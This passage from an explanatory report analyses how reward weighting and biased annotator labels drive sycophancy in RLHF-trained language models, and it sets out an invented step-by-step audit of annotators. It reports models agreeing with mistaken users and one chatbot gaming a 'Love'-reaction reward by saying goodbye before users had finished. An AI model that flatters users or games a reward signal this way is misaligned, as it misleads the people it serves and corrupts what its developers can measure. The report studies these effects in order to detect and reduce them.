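The agreeing answer scores highest once $w$ exceeds 0.75. The labels, both reward models, and the primary score's weight of 1 are unchanged, so the primary score has lost influence only relative to the feedback.

This can happen without any user behaving badly. People may like a friendly answer without knowing that it is false, and the developer decides how much their ratings count relative to correctness. A Shapley value for the feedback channel, like those for the nine UltraFeedback sources, would apply only at the weight used to calculate it.

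Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested such a weight on Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart (a "Love" reaction). Then they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
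|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 9.7% increase is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%), but the 28% increase is clear. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The hearts were probably sincere, but the model learned to say goodbye before users had finished.

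Because only the Love weight differed, this is stronger evidence about the effect of a signal's weight than the GPT-4o incident is. However, Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and they compared just one model at each weight.

### From a slight tilt to a large change

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how a small advantage in reward can change behaviour a lot. For a prompt in which the user is wrong, let $p$ be the probability that the starting language model agrees. As in the formula behind DPO, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{kr}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $k = 1/\beta$ is the optimisation pressure.

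Let $m_A$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_C$ the average over its correcting answers. The probability of agreement after training is

$$p'=\frac{p\,m_A}{p\,m_A+(1-p)\,m_C}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_A$ is larger than $m_C$. The paper also expresses this as a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

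$$p'-p=\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{agreement},\,e^{kr})}{\text{average of }e^{kr}}\;\approx\;k\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_A-\bar r_C)$$

The approximation holds when the pressure is weak. It depends on the mean reward gap, which is the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer has the agreeing scores from the two-signal example, and every correcting answer has the correct answer's scores. With $k=10$, which corresponds to $\beta=0.1$, training has these effects:

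| Feedback weight $w$ | Agreeing answer's lead | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | +0.2 | 65% |

In the last row, the odds of agreement start at 0.25. Training multiplies them by $e^{10\times0.2}$, or 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.85, a 65% chance of agreement. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed in only one of a thousand answers, the same reward would raise agreement to just 0.7%.

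Biased comparisons can produce such a lead on their own. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other, so a lead of 0.2 means that they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. If the reward model fits unlimited data perfectly, the mean reward gap is the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer.

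Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than correcting answers. Suppose all correcting answers have the same score, 90% of the agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the other 10% beat them only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09. Very weak pressure would slightly reduce agreement. At $k=10$, the popular agreeing answers make up most of the exponential average, and agreement rises from 20% to 93%. An auditor should therefore compare $m_A$ and $m_C$ at the pressure used in training, because the gap in mean scores can predict a change in the wrong direction.

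### When every annotator is slightly responsible

Suppose 1,000 annotators each choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for unbiased annotators. Together, they raise the language model's agreement from 20% to 65%. Without any one annotator's labels, the agreeing answer is still chosen 55% of the time, so each annotator's leave-one-out value is zero.

If any group of these annotators, however small, would give the reward model the same 55% preference, the first to join a coalition adds all 45 points and the others add nothing. Each annotator's Shapley value is then 45/1,000, or 0.045 points. The Banzhaf value is practically zero, as with the ten interchangeable annotators earlier. An auditor checking these individual values would find no one responsible, although the group caused the whole increase.

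Reading one person's labels wouldn't reveal the tilt either. With 67 comparisons each, the standard error of an individual's share is about 6 percentage points, larger than the 5-point tilt. Across all 67,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the tilt is obvious. Influence functions can help find individual sycophantic labels, but they aren't much use when the problem is a small excess of ordinary-looking choices.

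The auditor has to look for something the annotators share, such as their instructions, the interface or the feedback channel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many annotators in the same direction, and that checking whether annotators agree won't remove this bias. A better check is to have a second group label the same kind of pairs under different conditions. With 2,000 labels from each group, a difference of 5 percentage points would be about three standard errors.

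Users give thumbs ratings to answers to their own messages, so the obvious comparison is with ratings from people who didn't write the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that a rater who shares the user's misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. Independent raters would share the user's misconceptions less often.

### Tests of the theory

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. Public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers generated for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

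They then sampled several answers per prompt from another language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers had generated the two kinds of answers with different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone. They also didn't measure the bias of the annotators behind these reward models, so only the mathematics supports the link from biased comparisons to biased scores.

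Sycophancy can grow even when no annotator is biased. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included someone's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. When half the suggestions were right, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. At 10% and 25%, and without suggestions, the effect stayed near zero.

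In the runs where most suggestions were correct, following them tended to earn reward, so training reinforced the habit. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. At each step, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Added up over training, their estimates came within an average of 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy.

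Deleting wrong labels couldn't fix this, since every reward was correct. The developer would have to change the prompts, for example by including more wrong suggestions. The differences between runs are another reason to retrain with several seeds, since a source that caused sycophancy in two of three runs could look harmless in the third.

### Penalising agreement directly

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user:

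$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_A}{m_C}\right)$$

In the example with a lead of 0.2, the penalty is also 0.2, and agreement stays at 20%. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one produces the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The penalty doesn't remove the 20% that was there before training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers didn't test their version, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy. OpenAI used a related approach for GPT-5, according to a passage from its account of the model quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.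 This kind of correction suits a bias that many annotators share, because the developer doesn't have to decide whose labels to delete.

### Tracing goblins to a reward signal

A later case has better evidence about which signal was responsible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

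The company compared answers to the same training tasks with and without these words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. This is essentially the reward gap from the theory, measured for words like "goblin" instead of for agreement. The comparison identifies a particular signal, while the explanation of the GPT-4o incident includes no comparable measurement.

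The habit also spread to settings where it wasn't rewarded. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 used them more than its predecessor did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI doesn't report testing the two fixes separately, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown. Removing the original signal may not be enough to stop a habit once a model's answers have become training examples for the next model.

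## Auditing a feedback pipeline step by step

Tracing a habit to particular labels takes more steps than tracing the goblins to a reward signal, because no single method described so far can connect a measured habit to the people, prompts or instructions behind it.

| Method | Unit | Retraining | Effect of utility noise | Wrong or biased labels | Records needed | Results on preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
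| Leave-one-out | any | at least one model per member | swamps small effects | misses labels that others duplicate | a code for each unit | removing flagged pairs made a language model less compliant with harmful requests |
| Shapley | annotators, groups, sources | many models, or one per source under direct alignment | moderate | detects random errors, but tiny coalitions can distort values | a code for each unit | values for nine sources, for language models only |
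| Banzhaf | annotators, groups, sources | many models, each informative about every member | smallest in the worst case | detects random errors, but hides a taste that many share | a code for each unit | untested; the evidence comes from images and tables |
| Influence functions | single comparisons, or sums | none | scores describe one trained model | finds labels that oppose the target set | comparisons, plus codes for sums | ranked planted flattery labels above others with an AUC of 0.71 |
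| Repeated items, Dawid–Skene | annotators | none | none | measures random flips, not a shared bias | codes, plus repeats or overlap | small gain for a language model |
| Feature descriptions | datasets, annotators | none, except to test a cause | none | finds shared tastes, whether or not they are mistakes | comparisons, plus codes for personal weights | guided label reversals that raised safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% |

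The Banzhaf row is based on Wang and Jia, the influence row on Min and colleagues, and the last row on Movva and colleagues. The methods work best in combination. Influence functions take little enough compute to screen every comparison, semivalues can measure groups, and retraining can test the findings from both.

### An invented audit

Suppose 200 annotators have each labelled 500 comparisons, 100,000 in total. The reward model scores the flattering answer higher in 60% of test pairs, 10 percentage points above chance. The developer asks an auditor to find out why.

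The auditor starts by writing down the target set and the utility. The target set has 800 pairs in which the flattering answer is wrong, on the kinds of prompts that the annotators saw. The auditor uses 200 pairs for influence scores and the other 600 to measure utility, so that suspicions are never tested on the pairs that raised them. With 600 pairs, the 60% has a standard error of 2 points. The auditor also sets the number of training runs and the threshold for calling a value significant in advance, so that no one can choose them later to suit the results.

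The auditor next tests two explanations that don't involve any annotator. The developer had counted comparisons from a personal-advice project twice in training, and the base model may have favoured flattery from the start. The auditor trains eight models with the original settings, eight with equal source weights and eight on a different base model. If models trained on the same data vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.7 for each average and 1.0 for the difference between two averages. Equal weights lower the flattery from 10 points to 8.5, and the other base model lowers it to 9. Neither drop is clearly larger than the noise, so the auditor keeps the original settings and turns to the labels.

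Computing the influence scores takes roughly one pass over the data, and the auditor then adds them up for each annotator. As calculated earlier, 500 labels are enough to reveal someone whose labels are 30% sycophantic when everyone else's are 4%. Someone at 10% would stand out by only about one standard error, so screening can find an extreme annotator but not one with a mild lean. In this case nobody stands out, although many of the highest-scoring comparisons concern personal advice.

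The auditor then divides the annotators into ten groups of 20 by hiring date, because people who started together probably had the same training and instructions.

### What the budget allows

The standard error of a Banzhaf value is about $2s/\sqrt m$ for $m$ training runs whose utilities have a spread of $s$. With a spread of 2 points, 64 runs give a standard error of 0.5. The average annotator accounts for 10/200, or 0.05 points, which is a tenth of that. Making 0.05 equal to two standard errors takes

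$$m=\left(\frac{2\times 2}{0.025}\right)^2=25{,}600$$

runs. Even that isn't enough when the auditor tests 200 people. If none of them had any effect, about nine would still land more than two standard errors from zero by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for 200 annotators to 3.66 standard errors. An effect of 0.05 points then needs about 86,000 runs to reach the threshold, and an annotator with exactly that effect would still pass only half the time.

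Ten groups average 1 point each, which is two standard errors with 64 runs. Correcting for ten tests raises the threshold to 2.81 standard errors, or 1.4 points, so 64 runs are too few. With 200 runs, the standard error falls to 0.28 points and the threshold to 0.8 points. A group worth 1 point would then exceed the threshold about three times in four.

This assumes the spread stays at 2 points, but it may grow, because adding or removing 20 people at once changes the model more. A single group worth 6 points would raise the spread for every other group to 3.6 and their standard errors to 0.51. The regression used in *Kernel Banzhaf* avoids most of this increase, because it estimates all groups' effects together. A pilot of about 20 runs would show the actual spread before the auditor commits to the full budget.

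| Step | Models trained | Cost in full-size runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original training | 8 | 8 |
| Equal source weights | 8 | 8 |
| Second base model | 8 | 8 |
| Influence scores | 0 | about 1 |
| Banzhaf values for ten groups, on about half the data | 200 | 100 |
| Without the suspects, and without random groups | 16 | 13 |
| Second base model without the suspects | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 248 | about 144 |

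If a full-size run takes three hours on one machine, the audit takes 18 days of machine time. The 25,600 half-size runs for individual annotators would take more than four years.

### Retraining without the suspects

Suppose the fourth and seventh groups have Banzhaf values of 3.5 and 3.1 points, while the other eight lie between −0.5 and 0.7, below the threshold. If all ten values had been near zero, the auditor couldn't have cleared anyone, because Banzhaf values can be near zero even when most groups share a taste. Training one model on each group alone would help check for a shared taste.

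The auditor now trains eight models without data from the 40 suspect annotators. Removing a fifth of the data might by itself change how strongly the models favor flattery, so the auditor also trains eight models for comparison, each without data from a new random sample of 40 of the other annotators.

| Labels used | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9 |
| Without 40 random others | 9.5 | – |
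| Without the 40 suspects | 4 | 3.5 |

On the first base model, removing the suspects lowers flattery by 5.5 points more than removing the random annotators, with a standard error of 1.0. The suspects' labels have a similar effect on the second base model. The remaining 4 points must have another cause, such as the other annotators' labels or something the two base models learned in pretraining.

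### People, prompts or instructions

These 40 people may like flattery, but the prompts they labelled or the instructions they received could also explain the result. Suppose they labelled most of the personal-advice comparisons and were the first to receive new instructions asking for "supportive" answers. Removing their labels then removed the people, the prompts and the effect of the instructions together. The random groups had few advice prompts, so comparing against them can't separate the three explanations.

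Differences in prompts alone can make two identical annotators look different. Suppose both pick the flattering answer in 60% of advice comparisons and 20% of factual ones. If advice makes up 80% of the first annotator's work and 20% of the second's, the first picks flattery 52% of the time overall and the second 28%. Comparing them within each type of prompt removes the difference, but only if both have labelled enough of each type. Assigning comparisons at random is the best way to prevent the problem.

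Here the auditor has to collect new labels. The suspects and other annotators label the same 1,000 advice comparisons, with either the old or the new instructions assigned at random. Each comparison gets one label for each combination of annotator group and instructions. The table shows how often annotators in each combination pick the flattering answer.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
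|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 51% | 62% |
| Other annotators | 50% | 61% |

The instructions make a difference of 11 points and the choice of annotators makes a difference of 1. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.6, which doesn't account for the same person giving several labels. The developer should rewrite the instructions and relabel the affected comparisons rather than replace the 40 annotators, since new annotators would have been given the same instructions.

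*WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, provides a real example of confounding. In its second round of checking, reviewers rejected fewer items later in a session, partly because the six busiest reviewers, who each checked at least 40 items, had lower rejection rates in general. But all six also became more lenient after their first 20 items, so differences between reviewers don't explain the whole decline. If each had been equally likely to become stricter or more lenient, all six would have become more lenient only about once in 64 times. It is unclear whether they were getting tired or getting used to the task.

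### Records to keep

The developer has to collect most of the evidence for such checks while the annotators are working.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymous annotator code | adding up one person's labels |
| Time of each label | finding changes within a session, or after new instructions |
| Order of the tasks, and the side on which each answer appeared | separating fatigue from a change of task, and spotting someone who always picks the left answer |
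| Project and version of the instructions | testing shared causes before blaming people |
| Repeated items, some of them reworded | measuring how often people contradict themselves |
| Overlapping assignments | comparing people on the same comparisons |

Giving each of the 200 annotators 20 repeated items and 50 shared comparisons would add 14,000 labels, or 14% of the data. The shared comparisons would reveal only large differences between individuals, because a percentage based on 50 labels has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

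*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, included hidden repeats among the items its two annotators labelled. One annotator gave the same label again on 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other on 67. One of them also labelled more phrases annoying in the second batch than in the first (10.0% against 5.6% for papers from 2026). The rate was flat within each batch, so the change came between working days rather than gradually. The items were in random order, so this affected all types of text alike, which makes comparisons between types safer than the absolute rates.

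Some quality controls depend on these records too. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, randomised the side on which each model's image appeared and discarded responses from people who chose the same side almost every time. It also randomised the order of the comparisons for each group of annotators and allowed breaks.

Public preference data rarely allow such checks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or timing data needed to measure inconsistency. Laboratories' accounts can leave out annotators, as OpenAI's explanations of the GPT-4o update and the goblins do.

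### Testing for stress and fatigue

In the invented audit, the instructions were the shared cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes another, prolonged strain at work, which leads annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If, for illustration, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, comforting answers are chosen 3 points more often overall.

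Shared conditions also make annotators less informative than their number suggests. For groups of $n$ people whose judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within the group, the paper divides the number of annotators by

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 200 annotators provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

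Developers rarely have a direct measure of strain, so the framework relies on proxies such as the share of distressing prompts in an annotator's recent work, session length and the time between labels. An auditor could compare each annotator's choices after many distressing prompts with their choices after few, holding the prompt type and instruction version fixed. With 10,000 labels in each condition, the standard error of a difference in percentages is about 0.7 percentage points before adjusting for clustering. A shift that persists after these controls would support the hypothesis, and stable choices would count against it.

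The framework hasn't yet been applied to real annotators' records. The paper presents a hypothesis, an audit protocol and a planned pilot. The pilot would test how reliably software can measure comforting language in answers from three versions of Tulu 3, so even a successful result wouldn't show that annotators' stress had any effect. *It's Up to Interpretation* used language models as annotators, so it is weak evidence about people. It found that different simulated emotional states led to different preferences, and that standard measures of agreement couldn't distinguish this pattern from random noise.

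Some evidence from another task suggests that the quality of human annotation declines over time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of Setswana tweets. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which may mean the students were paying less attention, although a batch with more tweets of one sentiment would also produce longer runs. Working speed had no clear relation to agreement.

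The timestamps suggested another explanation. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the wider gaps in later batches to coursework deadlines. But the gaps grew as the project went on, so their effect is hard to separate from that of fatigue. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were discussing the tweets, even though the software hid their labels from each other.

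A randomised test would give a clearer answer. A developer could give randomly chosen annotators extra breaks or less distressing work, since it would be wrong to expose people to disturbing material just to see how their labels change. If these annotators' choices then differed from other annotators' choices on the same comparisons, working conditions would be the likely cause. The paper on rater state similarly suggests that better support and limits on exposure may improve the data as well as the annotators' wellbeing.

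### Pay, dismissal and privacy

A score that is good enough to decide whose labels to reread may be far too weak to justify cutting someone's pay. Suppose 10 of the 200 annotators strongly prefer flattery, and a screening test catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 190. The test flags about 18 people, more than half of them wrongly. A group value is even weaker evidence about any one annotator, because a group of 20 can have a high value due to five of its members or the instructions it was given.

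Attribution scores are also a poor basis for pay because they depend on other people's work. A careful annotator can have a leave-one-out value of zero just because a colleague labels in the same way. *ANML* (2026) proposes weighting contributors by the quality and origin of their data, and distinguishes people who contributed good data from people whose data mattered to the final model. Shapley values measure only whether the data mattered. Paying for time worked, with quality checks on items that have a clear correct answer, would keep a person's income from depending on how many colleagues share their judgement.

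Paying annotators for agreement would give them a reason to guess what the majority will choose instead of reporting their own view. Their labels would become more alike, and a shared bias would be harder to detect.

Consistency checks can also miss honest misunderstandings. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can label repeated items the same way each time, so the developer has to ask them how they understood the task. Before imposing any penalty, the developer should show the annotator the labels in question, check the prompts and instructions the annotator was given, and let them respond. Someone who had no part in the first decision should then review the case.

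The records pose risks to workers. A code without a name can still identify someone if the records also include working hours, location and opinions on sensitive subjects. The developer can keep the key that links codes to names away from the auditors, round the times in any shared copy and delete the key when it is no longer needed. Tests for stress need particular care because managers could use the same logs to pick out people who are struggling. An audit of working conditions needs only group averages, so the developer has no reason to give managers individual results.
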